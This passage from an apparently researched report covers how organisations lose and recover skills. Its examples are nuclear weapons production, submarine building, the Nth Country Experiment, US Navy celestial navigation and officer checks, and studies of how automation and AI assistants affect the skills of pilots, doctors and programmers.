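Forgotten skills do not account for all of this time and money. NNSA is trying to make far more pits than Los Alamos ever has, and between 2002 and 2014 the government considered and dropped four proposals for larger facilities. Still, the case shows that the need for people, buildings and safety approvals can delay a restart for years even when the production records have survived.

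Britain's Astute submarines are better evidence for the loss of skills. British shipbuilders had designed and built one class of nuclear submarine after another since the late 1950s, and experienced staff taught their successors on the job. After the Cold War the government cut military spending, and a long gap followed between the Vanguard and Astute classes. *Learning from Experience* (2011), a RAND study for the UK Ministry of Defence, concluded that the country's design and construction skills had atrophied during this gap, which made the Astute programme slower and more expensive.

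The Ministry had expected computer-aided design software to reduce the hours of labour, but it did not. The gap was not the only cause of trouble, because the Ministry had also handed many of its responsibilities to private companies that were not ready for them. Electric Boat, an American submarine builder, eventually helped. RAND criticizes both the Ministry and the companies for not understanding how much the gap would cost, though it does not argue that the government should have avoided the gap whatever the expense. It also criticizes the Ministry for leaving the rebuilding of skills out of its budget and schedule, whereas NNSA had at least allowed time for relearning how to make Fogbank.

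The third case is NASA's F-1 engine, five of which powered the first stage of each Saturn V Moon rocket. Engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama took apart a stored F-1 and scanned its parts in three dimensions. In January 2013 they test-fired an F-1 gas generator, which drives the engine's fuel and oxygen pumps. Drawings of the engine had survived, but the original builders had done much of the welding and fitting by hand and made adjustments that the drawings left out. The Marshall engineers could find many of these adjustments by examining a real engine. However, they did not have to make a new F-1, and firing an old component shows that people can restore and operate it, which is much easier than manufacturing one.

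### Keeping a production line running

The most direct way to avoid a restart is to keep production going, even at a few items a year. This keeps workers in practice and gives apprentices something to learn on. It also gives suppliers a reason to stay in business and makes faults easier to trace.

Keeping a production line running preserves only the skills the line uses. Making ten plutonium pits a year at Los Alamos could not have preserved the ability to make 1,000 a year, or even 80, because larger numbers need more equipment, space and trained people. Staff who repeat one design may also lose the ability to create another. For example, shipyard workers could build an existing class of submarine for years without anyone practising the design of a new one.

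The main obstacle is paying for things that nobody needs yet. Los Alamos stopped making pits because it had finished the order, and only two years later the government wanted many more. NNSA kept some of the work going, spending an average of $226 million a year on pit production activities from 2005 to 2020, including maintenance, new equipment and developing manufacturing processes. That probably preserved some skills, but it did not prevent another restart. The published figures are not enough to determine whether making a few pits a year after 2012 would have been cheaper.

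Submarine builders face the same difficulty for a different reason. Submarines now last longer, so navies replace them less often, and RAND expected the gaps between programmes to grow. A government can spread out its orders to keep a shipyard busy, but it then pays for the yard and its staff for longer.

### Has anyone measured whether preservation works?

TVA planned to judge its programme by counting the posts it had assessed and the plans it had carried out, and by checking whether performance held steady or improved despite retirements. Performance is closer to the real aim than the counts, which measure effort. But it is hard to interpret, because a plant can run well for years after an expert leaves if the rare fault that only he could fix does not occur. TVA's guide reports only preliminary results, which suggested that the process directed attention to the most critical knowledge.

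Los Alamos publishes similar numbers. About 4,000 employees have taken its introductory course on nuclear weapons since 2019, and the laboratory estimates that a package of learning material for the W93 team saves each new member 55 hours of searching. That is useful, but the estimate does not measure whether an engineer can now do something that only a retired colleague could do before.

The glovebox academy comes closest to measuring know-how, because its students must perform the work in front of an assessor and repeat the assessment every two years, but it tests known tasks under supervision. An organisation could check rarer skills in the same way. TVA, for example, could give Byron's pupils pipes whose corrosion it had measured by other means and see how many they judged correctly without him present. It could also compare posts that had a preservation plan with similar posts that did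 not.

Brian Albright, a senior physicist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, says in the laboratory's 2026 magazine that the high proportion of new staff makes mentoring and passing on knowledge harder. The laboratory's technical workforce is larger than ever, yet its rate of journal publication has fallen, and a group of senior scientists is studying why. Possible explanations include inexperience and a shift towards production work.

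GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026) examined NNSA's plans for science and engineering over the next 20 years. NNSA had ranked 46 facility investments by importance and urgency. It had also collected initial estimates of its workforce needs, but had not finished analysing them because officials had focused on facilities to meet a deadline. In August 2026, NNSA promised to complete the workforce analysis by the end of 2027.

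## Can a separate team recreate or check a design without its makers?

Interviews, archives and apprenticeships all rely on the people who already have the knowledge. An organisation can test how much it depends on them by giving their work to someone else. In the 1960s, an American nuclear weapons laboratory asked newcomers to design a bomb from published sources. In the 1990s, an experienced team with full access to the records re-examined a warhead designed by a rival American laboratory.

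### The Nth Country Experiment

In early 1964 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France had nuclear weapons, and American analysts were trying to work out which country might get them next. They called this the Nth country problem. The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified American documents, says the Nth Country Experiment grew out of this concern. It has not established exactly why managers at Livermore, a weapons laboratory in California, decided to run the experiment.

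According to Frank's *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (1967), the experiment was meant to test whether a few capable physicists who were unfamiliar with nuclear weapons could produce a credible design using only unclassified information. It dealt only with design, though a country that wanted a bomb would also have to obtain nuclear material. Frank, a Livermore weapons designer, coordinated the technical correspondence.

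David Dobson and David Pipkorn started in May 1964 and worked half-time. Robert Selden, an Army research associate, joined them full-time in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. All three had earned doctorates in 1964 in areas of physics unrelated to weapons. The laboratory expected the experiment to last a year. The designers submitted their draft report in December 1966, after about three person-years of work, and the laboratory carried out a hypothetical test of the design in April 1967.

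A short memorandum set out the operating rules. The designers could use any unclassified information, but they had to be able to identify every source and record as much of their progress as possible in writing. An informal committee monitored them, and all communication about the substance of the work had to be in writing so that the committee could not influence the designers casually or without leaving a record. *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment*, a follow-up report by Dobson, Selden and Frank (1969), explains that even a raised eyebrow or a surprised expression could have given something away.

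The designers could ask the committee for help instead of doing every calculation themselves, since a real country would have support staff. They had to state the problem, its conditions and the result they wanted. The laboratory's specialists then did what the designers had asked, using only methods from the open literature, and volunteered nothing else. Dobson and colleagues compare the committee to a New Englander who, when a tourist asks whether this road goes to Boston, says yes without mentioning that the tourist is heading the wrong way.

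This rule made the experiment much harder, because a team cannot ask for a calculation unless it knows which one it needs. The designers thought that a major part of the problem was coming up with the right questions.

The last rule told them to assume that anyone could make any material into any shape. This removed manufacturing and procurement from the experiment.

It was hard to keep three people from learning about weapons inside a weapons laboratory. Before the hypothetical test, Dobson and Selden listed what they had known at the start, which buildings they had entered, and every remark that might have helped them. A colleague once began telling Dobson something about nuclear weapons, and Dobson cut him off and left. Another time, a secretary rushed to collect seminar notices that had gone out before they were declassified, and the designers concluded that the subject must be important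 to the laboratory. They noted that they would have ignored such remarks from people who knew nothing about weapons.

### Why one year became three

The designers had their first complete design in December 1965. They thought around then that another month or two of calculations would give them a final version, but they did not submit one until September 1966. They later wrote that they would have submitted the earlier design if they had known how long the rest would take. They kept underestimating the time remaining throughout the last year, which Selden later called "incredible".

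The way the designers worked caused part of the delay. For the first year and a half they mostly worked separately, duplicated some of each other's effort, and tried hardest when the committee wanted to see their notebooks. The rules also slowed them down, because they had to spend a great deal of time wording requests and interpreting the replies. Senior laboratory staff answered the requests, and the designers postponed or dropped some because they did not want to look foolish. They skipped one request in the hope of finishing sooner, then spent longer satisfying themselves that their own estimates were adequate.

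Frank thought the designers had missed a vital chance to explain and defend their ideas to equally talented colleagues from different backgrounds. They also regretted that they could not learn by helping to build the device and prepare a test. Writing the final report made up for some of this. It took about half a person-year, and they found it improved their understanding of the design.

The three person-years are a poor estimate of what a real country would need. A real team could have saved time by talking freely to its support staff, but those staff might have been less skilled than Livermore's.

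### How good was the design?

The laboratory considered the experiment a success. Frank told audiences at later briefings that this was unclassified, although almost any further detail was secret. A State Department notice for one of these briefings, published by the National Security Archive, describes the result as a "workable" design. Decades later, Dobson told a journalist that Frank had said the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

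In *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2012) objected that nothing in the uncensored parts of the 1967 report showed that anyone except the designers expected the device to work. Two Livermore physicists, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, had reviewed the design for that report. Their calculations, which used computer programs unavailable to the designers, disagreed with some of the designers' figures. The physicists also found that the calculated size of the explosion was so sensitive to uncertain assumptions that the designers' confidence in it seemed unwarranted.

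The 1969 report weakens Wellerstein's objection because it shows that the laboratory itself called the experiment successful. But the Department of Energy has removed the results from the public version, so outsiders cannot tell what the laboratory counted as success. Dobson's recollection is also inconclusive, because he remembered learning the outcome after a farewell presentation, whereas the 1967 report records that the designers received the test results that spring. The evidence best suggests that the device would have exploded, but that its designers had no good grounds for predicting how powerful the explosion would be.

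Eby and Germain also questioned the designers' choice of bomb. The designers picked the harder of the two known types of fission bomb, partly because they found it more challenging and appealing. They acknowledged that they could have finished the easier one much sooner. The reviewers thought the choice was natural for scientists, but noted that a government might be more interested in quick results.

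The designers were also abler than most physicists. When asked at the briefings whether any three physicists could have done the same, Frank suggested that they could not. Livermore selected its researchers strictly, and he placed these three in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. They also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which the wartime designers at Los Alamos did not, and they could read two decades of published research on related subjects. Knowing that a bomb was possible matters less for a rebuild test, because an organisation that has lost a capability also knows that it can be done.

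### Does the experiment contradict the argument about tacit knowledge?

Three newcomers produced a workable design from published sources, which seems to contradict MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument that nuclear weapons could be partly uninvented. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their definition of explicit knowledge as information that people can store and transfer by impersonal means such as documents. Livermore's operating rules allowed the designers almost no other kind of knowledge.

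The experiment mostly doesn't conflict with MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument, because it covered only part of the work they had in mind. They recalled in The Independent that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join wartime Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually had several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated. The Livermore designers could skip these tasks because they were allowed to assume any material in any shape. A team that needed Fogbank could have specified it under that rule without having to make it.

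Frank himself did not claim that documents were enough. He told audiences that after the Second World War many people believed the atomic bomb had a secret that would fit on a few pieces of paper. The physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed the Soviet Union a description of the bomb with a detailed diagram in June 1945, as MacKenzie (1996) recounts in *Knowing Machines*. Frank accepted that stolen blueprints could convey some basic facts, but he said that most technical people would consider understanding much harder to transfer and at least as important.

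Some disagreement remains about the design work itself. The Livermore group did have to reinvent the bomb, as MacKenzie and Spinardi would expect, but its paper design took only three person-years. The argument about tacit knowledge therefore looks weaker for paper designs than for finished weapons.

Even so, the newcomers could not tell how good their design was. Eby and Germain could judge it better because their laboratory had calibrated its methods against real explosions. In a country that had lost all its weapon designers and did not test, three talented physicists might have written the same report, but nobody could have judged whether the design was good.

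### Dual revalidation of the W76

During the Cold War, the American laboratories Los Alamos and Livermore regularly competed to design warheads, and nuclear tests gave them the ultimate evidence that a design worked. After testing ended in 1992, they relied more on computer models and on reviews of each other's work. *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) describes this history. It was written by a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science.

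In dual revalidation, a second laboratory with full access to the data assesses a warhead independently of the laboratory that designed it. The W76, which later needed new Fogbank, was the first warhead to go through this. One team came from Los Alamos, which had designed the nuclear part, and the other from Livermore. Both included engineers from Sandia, which was responsible for the non-nuclear parts.

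The two teams worked separately for several years. Each studied the design, the test history and the findings from routine inspections. Each then assessed whether the warhead could still meet its military requirements and which parts needed replacing. The teams were not completely independent, because both drew most of their specialists in non-nuclear components from the same Sandia site.

The National Academies date the exercise to 1996 and 1997. However, a panel that Congress had set up to review the stockpile reported in November 1999 that it had taken about three and a half years. The panel, whose chairman was John S. Foster, was writing much closer to the event, so its figure is probably more reliable. Its report, by Agnew, Foster and colleagues (1999), *FY 1999 Report*, does not put a dollar figure on the exercise, but calls it far too slow. GAO counted nine types of weapon in the stockpile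 in 2000. At three and a half years each, a full round would take:

9 × 3.5 = 31.5 years

This agrees with the panel's estimate of more than 30 years. The exercise also took time from experienced designers whom the laboratories badly needed for other work.

The panel nevertheless wanted dual revalidation to continue in a more efficient form, and reported broad agreement that the laboratories had learned a lot from it. The proposed alternative was re-baselining, which means building a computer model of a weapon that reproduces its test history. Agnew and colleagues objected that this was too limited and lacked true peer review. They had reason to want a second opinion on the models, because the existing programs contained tens of thousands of equations and numbers, some from dependable experiments and some from rough guesses. Analysts needed years of experience to use the programs well.

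### What replaced it

The laboratories did not continue dual revalidation. They turned to smaller and less formal reviews, which people considered less cumbersome.

In 2001 Livermore took over the refurbishment of the W80, a cruise missile warhead that Los Alamos had designed. Neither laboratory had previously taken charge of evaluating a warhead designed by the other. Livermore's staff had to review the whole design before they could plan the refurbishment, and Los Alamos then reviewed their work. This was a more practical test than dual revalidation, because Livermore had to act on its understanding of the warhead and eventually became responsible for the nuclear part. But Los Alamos was still there to correct any mistakes.

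The Independent Nuclear Weapons Assessment Process followed in 2008. The director of Los Alamos or Livermore asks questions about his laboratory's warheads, and a team at the other laboratory investigates them with its own models and reports directly to him. No funding depends on the answer. Some current and former directors told the National Academies that the process works because neither laboratory wins or loses.

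In an earlier competition to design the Reliable Replacement Warhead, each team criticised the other's design at a large meeting in front of government officials. The criticism improved both designs but also caused resentment that had not faded by 2015. The newer process, in which a director specifies the questions, is easier on people's feelings, but the director may leave out a problem he has never thought of.

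Federal law still allows something close to the original exercise. The U.S. Code's *Annual assessments and reports to the President and Congress* permits but does not require the head of NNSA to establish dual validation teams. Their members must come from the laboratory without lead responsibility for the warhead. They must have access to the inspection and underground test data for every weapon in the stockpile, make their own calculations, and run their own experiments.

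The same law requires laboratory directors to use red teams, which include experts from the other two laboratories, to challenge the annual assessments. Dual validation is a more thorough check, in which a team repeats the analysis from the data, but Congress left it optional. Repeating the analysis is more likely than reviewing it to reveal a mistake in a step that looks reasonable to every reader.

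### What the National Academies found in 2015

The National Academies concluded that peer review at the laboratories was healthy. Each laboratory took part in about 800 weapons-related reviews a year, roughly half of them internal.

In several of the committee's examples, outsiders contributed something the laboratories had missed. Sandia's own reviewers overlooked a mathematical error in work on a safety signal, but a reviewer from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment who had not worked on weapons systems found it. Los Alamos and Livermore had long disagreed about how much plutonium ageing mattered, until someone with experience of nuclear fuel but none of weapons suggested a method that both laboratories adopted. The laboratories supplied these examples themselves, so the examples show that outsiders can help but not how often they do.

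The committee also valued that Los Alamos and Livermore used different computer programs and different models of the same materials. If two teams with different assumptions get similar answers, that is better evidence than one team's answer. Some observers worried that this advantage was shrinking because staff were moving between the laboratories and officials were encouraging them to share programs.

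The committee was much more worried about design skills. The laboratories had not held a full competition to design the nuclear part of a warhead since 1992, and recent design studies had ended with computer models. In 2015 the committee expected that within about a decade no staff would have hands-on experience of designing and testing nuclear weapons. It recommended a series of competitions in which teams would build a prototype that would never enter the stockpile and test it without a nuclear explosion. Without building prototypes, designers would not find out whether anyone could manufacture their designs. Dobson, Pipkorn and Selden had lacked the same kind of feedback half a century earlier.

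### Newcomers and expert rivals

The two kinds of test reveal different weaknesses. Livermore kept the newcomers away from its experts and secret records, so their success showed how far general ability and published knowledge could take them, but nothing about the condition of any existing warhead. The W76 teams could examine an existing warhead, but their work could not show whether a new generation could do the same, because they already had the necessary experience.

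Expert rivals are also likely to share some mistaken beliefs, because they work in the same small field and rely on the same old test data. That may be why an outsider with no weapons experience could help with the plutonium question. As experienced staff retire from both laboratories, each can keep reviewing the other's work every year but will be less likely to notice a fault.

Neither kind of test was likely to expose the problem with Fogbank, which appeared only in production. The Nth Country designers did not have to make anything. The W76 teams reviewed a warhead that used Fogbank about a year before the government decided to resume making the material, but they were assessing the warhead's design and condition. Neither the Foster panel nor the National Academies mentions any attempt to remake the warhead's materials.

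An organisation that fears its experts are wrong should ask rivals to check their work. One that fears losing its experts will learn more from a trial with newcomers, but it has to hold the trial while the experts are still there. Livermore needed experienced designers to answer the newcomers' requests without giving hints, and to judge whether the finished design would work.

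## Can people still do the work when the automation is switched off?

Automation can erode a capability even while experts are still working. This happened to the US Navy with celestial navigation, the method of finding a ship's position from the sun, moon, planets and stars. The Navy stopped teaching it when satellites seemed to make it unnecessary, and later spent years bringing it back.

### How the Navy dropped the subject

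By 1995 the Global Positioning System (GPS) could locate a ship to within feet. A review panel at the US Naval Academy then judged the required course in celestial navigation outdated, and the Academy cut it in 1998, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In the era of GPS, Naval Academy revives celestial navigation*. The Navy's own account, *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015), dates the removal to 2006. Both dates may be right if the Academy kept some lessons after it cut the full course. The Navy ended celestial navigation training across the rest of the fleet in 2006.

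Rear Admiral Michael White, who headed the Navy's training, explained why the Navy had stopped teaching officers celestial navigation in an NPR story, Michigan Public's *U.S. Navy Brings Back Navigation By The Stars For Officers*. Training time was limited, and young officers had to learn the Voyage Management System, a complex electronic chart. The choice was reasonable, but the Navy also stopped inspecting ships for celestial navigation, as Naval Today's *USS Bonhomme Richard sailors navigate by the stars* reports. Without inspections, headquarters had little chance of finding out how quickly the skill was fading.

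The Navy restored celestial navigation training for ships' navigators and their assistants in 2011, and the Naval Academy resumed brief lessons in 2015. By then officers were worried that an enemy could jam GPS or shoot down its satellites. The revival was fairly easy because the Navy, unlike the team that had to remake Fogbank, could learn from an institution that had kept the skill. The US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it, and one of its instructors shared his materials with the Naval Academy.

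### What a sextant measures

A sextant measures the angle between the horizon and a star or other body in the sky. At any moment, each star is directly overhead at one point on Earth, which the navigator works out from an almanac and an accurate clock. An observer at that point would measure 90 degrees. For every 60 nautical miles the observer is from it, in any direction, the angle falls by one degree:

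distance from the point, in nautical miles = 60 × (90 − measured angle in degrees)

If the star is 40 degrees above the horizon, the ship is somewhere on a circle 3,000 nautical miles from the point directly beneath the star. The navigator already knows roughly where the ship is, so only a short piece of the circle matters. On a chart that piece is almost straight, and navigators call it a line of position. A sight of a second star gives another line, and the ship is where the two cross.

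An error of one minute of arc (a sixtieth of a degree) in the sun's measured angle moves the ship's line of position by one nautical mile. Because the Earth turns, a clock error of four seconds can move it just as far. *NVIC Method*, an assessment sheet for merchant officers, requires candidates to measure the angle to within half a minute of arc and the time to within two seconds, so each measurement can add an error of up to half a nautical mile. Lieutenant Commander Ryan Rogers, who taught navigation at the Naval Academy, told the Los Angeles Times that a skilled navigator could get within 1.5 miles. In HeraldNet's *Naval Academy students again learn to sail by the stars*, his colleague Alex Reardon put the possible error at several miles, compared with yards for GPS.

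### Three hours or 26

The Academy's new teaching took up three hours of a broader navigation course. Ocean Navigator reported that students saw slides, did homework and took tests on the theory, but did not learn to use a sextant. Peter Hogan, who took one of the classes, thought they taught the theory very well but guessed that learning to use a sextant could take a whole year. Some midshipmen also encountered celestial navigation on summer cruises.

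The Navy's Surface Warfare School in Newport, Rhode Island, gave officers 26 hours of training, including sextant practice. They learned to convert their measurements into lines of position and plot them to obtain a fix, a position calculated from observations.

After three hours, a student can explain why the method works but could not be relied on to find the ship's position. After 26 hours, an officer has practised the main steps and could probably get a rough position, slowly and in good weather. O'Donnell and Chlaupek, two Navy navigators, are more confident. They write in *Ships must practice celestial navigation* (2025) that any graduate of the Newport navigator course can navigate this way with paper charts and STELLA, the Navy's calculation software. They add that mastering the skill takes practice at sea, and STELLA still needs a working computer.

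Many officers have not had that practice. Since 2015, Navy rules have required every ship to complete a set routine of celestial navigation each day. O'Donnell, who supervises the Newport course, asked more than 1,000 of his students whether they had ever completed the routine. Fewer than half had, and most admitted it was the first part of the job they dropped when paperwork piled up. His count was informal and measured practice, not skill, but no fleet-wide test of celestial navigation seems to have followed the revival. The Coast Guard also required its largest ships to stay proficient, but most sextants got more attention during annual property inventories than from watch officers, according to an article published by the U.S. Naval Institute.

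### The voyage of the USS Essex

In February 2022 the USS Essex, an amphibious assault ship, sailed more than 1,800 nautical miles from Hawaii to San Diego with the electronic navigation displays on its bridge switched off or hidden. O'Donnell and Chlaupek, then the ship's navigator under the name Stanton, also banned STELLA, the Navy's celestial navigation software, and did the calculations by hand. They write that the voyage took five days, while the U.S. Navy's *Stars Guide Essex Home* gives six.

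On the first day the ship drifted 5 nautical miles off its planned track. It stayed within 2 miles for the rest of the voyage, and by San Diego the team was consistently plotting within 1 mile.

The navigators found the waiting difficult. They routinely went 12 hours overnight without a fix, because a sextant needs a visible horizon, and cloud twice extended the gap to more than 15 hours. After correcting the course in the evening, they could not find out until morning whether they had been right. Steering one degree off course for 12 hours at 16 knots puts a ship well over 3 nautical miles out of place:

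16 × 12 × sin 1° ≈ 3.4 nautical miles

Officers who are used to electronic charts see the effect of every course change immediately. On the Essex, they had to make small corrections and trust them for half a day, which is hard to learn in a classroom.

Staff in another compartment tracked the ship by GPS and had orders to intervene if it strayed 10 nautical miles. The bridge team was not completely cut off from GPS. According to the Navy's article, nobody shared the ship's logged position with the team, but O'Donnell and Chlaupek write that the quartermaster on watch, who kept one of the two paper plots, read the GPS coordinates for the log. There is no sign that anyone used them to improve the plot, but in a stricter test somebody outside the team would have kept the log.

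The bigger limitation is that the crew of the Essex had prepared for months with excellent teachers. They had kept practice plots on two earlier ocean crossings and compared them with GPS. During the voyage, O'Donnell and Stanton were on or near the bridge for about 18 hours a day and spent three to four of those hours working out the sights. Many quartermasters could measure the sun's angle, but one of these two experts then did the calculation. The voyage therefore showed that the Navy could rebuild the skill on a particular ship, but not how an ordinary crew would manage if GPS failed without warning.

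The destroyer USS Porter made a similar Atlantic crossing in 2023. By 2026 the Newport course had grown from five weeks to seven, and the Navy had ordered ships to practise celestial navigation on every open-ocean crossing, according to the Department of War's *Graduates of Navy's Surface Navigation Course Steer Fleet*. The Navy will probably need inspections to enforce the order, because so many officers had skipped the daily routine.

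### When the signal is wrong

Ships now lose reliable GPS often enough that navigating without it is a practical problem. The Insider's *At least 1,000 civilian ships in the Persian Gulf* reports that analysts at Starboard Maritime Intelligence counted at least 1,000 civilian ships with navigation difficulties there after 28 February 2026. Some ships' tracks appeared to run straight across land, a sign that somebody was transmitting false signals. The National's *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (2026) reports that a witness told a UK parliamentary hearing that jamming had affected 970 ships a day in the Strait of Hormuz in June. Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency has advised shipping companies to work out how they would operate without GPS.

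Celestial navigation suits the open ocean, but a sextant would not be much help in a narrow strait, where an error of a mile or two could put a ship aground. Crews there need to take bearings on landmarks and use radar. So an organisation that wants a manual fallback has to practise the one that suits the likely failure.

Manual skills cannot always make up for a lost system. Major General Paul Tedman, a former head of UK Space Command, told the same hearing that soldiers still learn to use a map and compass. But he did not think an army brigade could fight efficiently that way, because about 3,000 of its systems rely on space.

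When signals are false, a crew must also notice that something is wrong while the equipment appears to be working. In 2013 the minesweeper USS Guardian ran onto a reef in the Philippines. Its digital chart showed the reef in the wrong place, and a Navy investigation found that the crew had relied only on GPS-based positions and failed to heed lighthouses. O'Donnell believes that students who learn paper methods first are better at spotting a display that doesn't look right, though he offers no measurements to support this. If he is right, manual training is useful every day and not only in an emergency.

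### The ship-handling checks

The Navy did measure a related skill, ship driving. Its ships had four serious accidents in 2017, including two collisions that killed 17 sailors, and Navy reviewers identified weak training in ship driving as one of the causes. From January to March 2018, the Surface Warfare Officers School tested 164 randomly selected junior officers in simulators. All had recently qualified as officer of the deck, the person in charge of the bridge watch. Three inspectors from outside the officer's chain of command ran each assessment, according to GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2019).

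Only 27 of the 164 officers passed with no concerns. The inspectors had some concerns about 108 and significant concerns about 29. School officials said those 29 probably should not have qualified, because they had broken fundamental rules of ship driving, among other problems. These officers had all already satisfied a commanding officer, so the Navy's ordinary qualification process had missed problems that an independent test revealed.

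The Navy wanted to test its most junior qualified officers and refused when ships' commanders tried to put forward their most seasoned ones, Vice Admiral Richard Brown told The Washington Times (2018). The sample suited that purpose, but the results do not describe Navy officers in general.

In 2019 the school tested 66 more officers, chosen at random. *Measurement and Analysis of Officer of the Deck Competency* (Cunha and Salazar, 2020) reports that their scores had almost the same distribution as in 2018. GAO reports that 38 officers tested by July 2019 had taken their basic course before the Navy changed it, so the similar scores do not show that the new training failed.

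It is less clear how much time at sea helps. In an earlier report, Cunha and Dearth (2019) found that officers with more days of experience on deck scored higher in the 2018 data. Cunha and Salazar found no correlation between experience and proficiency in the 2019 data, though they warned that the sample was small. The median officer had 200 hours of experience, with a range of 18 to 855 hours from the 5th to the 95th percentile, and most had not stood a watch in the previous 90 days. The school also tested 18 students who had taken a trial version of a new course but had never been to sea. Some of them outperformed qualified officers with more than a year's experience, which suggests that the quality of practice matters as well as the hours.

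The Navy finished its second fleet-wide check by April 2020. It then replaced these checks with ten assessments spread over an officer's career, according to the follow-up notes to GAO's *Navy Readiness*. The Navy now also compares officers' logbooks with their assessment results, and by February 2024 it had data on more than 1,400 officers.

These checks tested ordinary ship driving. They are a good model for testing a skill independently, but poor evidence that automation had weakened it. The Navy had no earlier scores for comparison, and the reviews also cited inadequate training and experience as causes.

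### Losing a skill or never acquiring it

An organisation can lose a skill even if none of its members forgets anything, because new members may never learn it. A naval officer who could use a sextant in 1990 and no longer can may need only a refresher. An officer who joined in 2008 may never have learned, and so needs a full course and meanwhile cannot teach anyone else. By 2015 most of the Navy's newest officers had never learned celestial navigation, and the ship-handling checks also covered people who had only recently qualified.

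To show that people have lost a skill, researchers have to measure it before and after the automation arrives. They can show that people failed to learn it in the first place by comparing learners who had the automation with similar learners who did not.

### Experienced pilots and doctors

Airline pilots spend much of each flight supervising an autopilot. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still read the instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of position without a map display, deciding what to do next, and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while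 the automation was flying tended to do worse on these mental tasks.

The pilots were trained professionals who had once had to demonstrate these skills, so the results suggest that the skills had declined. But the experiment was small and had no earlier scores for the same pilots, who may never have been equally good at every task. It is better evidence of which skills are weak than of how far they have declined. An organisation that tested only the physical part of the job might wrongly conclude that its staff could manage without the automation.

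The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI software can highlight possible adenomas, growths that may become cancerous. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied how doctors who regularly used such software performed without it (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025).

Researchers compared procedures that 19 experienced doctors did without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced the software and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The fall was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*.

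The doctors already had the skill, so this is the most direct evidence here of loss. But nobody had randomly assigned doctors to use the software or go without it, so the patients may have differed between the two periods, or something else at the centres may have changed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline. Romańczyk told Rogelberg (2025), a reporter at Fortune, that the result had surprised him, and he could only speculate that overreliance was part of the cause. Three months is too short to tell whether the doctors would have recovered their skill with a little unassisted practice.

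Other research on colonoscopy is more encouraging. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a study by Okumura and colleagues as a reassuring signal. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with the software performed better in later colonoscopies than those who trained conventionally. The study included only six doctors. Because it concerns learning, it does not contradict the Polish finding about experienced doctors. In June 2026, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues published a prospective trial that covers both learning and deskilling and includes doctors with different levels of experience.

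### Learners who have AI from the start

Most recent experiments with programmers and students are about acquiring skills. In a trial at the AI developer Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave some professional software engineers an AI assistant while they learned an unfamiliar code library. These engineers scored 17% lower on a later quiz than those who learned without it, and they did not finish significantly faster, according to the summary in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026). The difference was 0.738 standard deviations, which means that if the scores followed a bell curve, about 77% of the engineers who learned without AI did better than the average AI user.

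The engineers were new to the library, so they had no knowledge of it to lose. The trial shows that AI can leave people with a poorer grasp of new material, but not that it makes them forget how to program. A quiz also only partly measures whether someone could build or repair software with the library.

Screen recordings suggested that engineers who delegated the work to the AI learned less than those who stayed engaged with the material. But the engineers chose how to use the AI, so those who stayed engaged may have learned more because they were more motivated.

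Other trials have produced different results. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found that students with access to AI did better on a test than students without it, and that a smaller advantage remained a week later. AI access also made students more likely to break the test's rules, so some of the apparent learning may have been cheating. Excluding rule-breakers still left a benefit of 0.15 to 0.27 standard deviations, depending on how they were identified.

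An earlier experiment with beginners, *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), found no harm either. Those who had trained with a code generator did about as well without it as those who had never had one. A week later they did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. The tools of 2023 could do far less of a programmer's work than those of 2026, so this result may not hold for people learning now.

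*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* also describes a set of trials with 1,222 participants in which AI improved immediate performance but reduced later unassisted performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. The harm was concentrated among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints. Together with the Anthropic trial, this result makes it plausible that how people use AI matters more than whether they have it. Nobody has yet shown this conclusively, because participants in these trials chose how to use it.

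Observational data leave the same doubt. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Signs of AI use in practice were associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those linked to the teams for two elite programming competitions. These competitors may have used AI in ways that helped them learn, or they may have been likely to improve anyway.

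*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) shows why testing people with their tools is not enough. Participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with the option of AI help, then alone again. In the last phase, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. Participants chose whether to ask, so the help may not have caused the whole difference. But the scores of those who used AI consistently overestimated how well they later did alone, and an employer who saw only their assisted work would overestimate their unaided ability too.

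## What happens when an organisation loses all its computers at once?

On 27 June 2017 the Danish company A.P. Moller-Maersk, which ships about a fifth of the world's containers, lost nearly all its Windows computers in about an hour. Unlike the crew of the Essex, who had months to prepare for sailing without their electronic displays, Maersk had no warning and no plan for working without its computers.

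### The attack on Maersk

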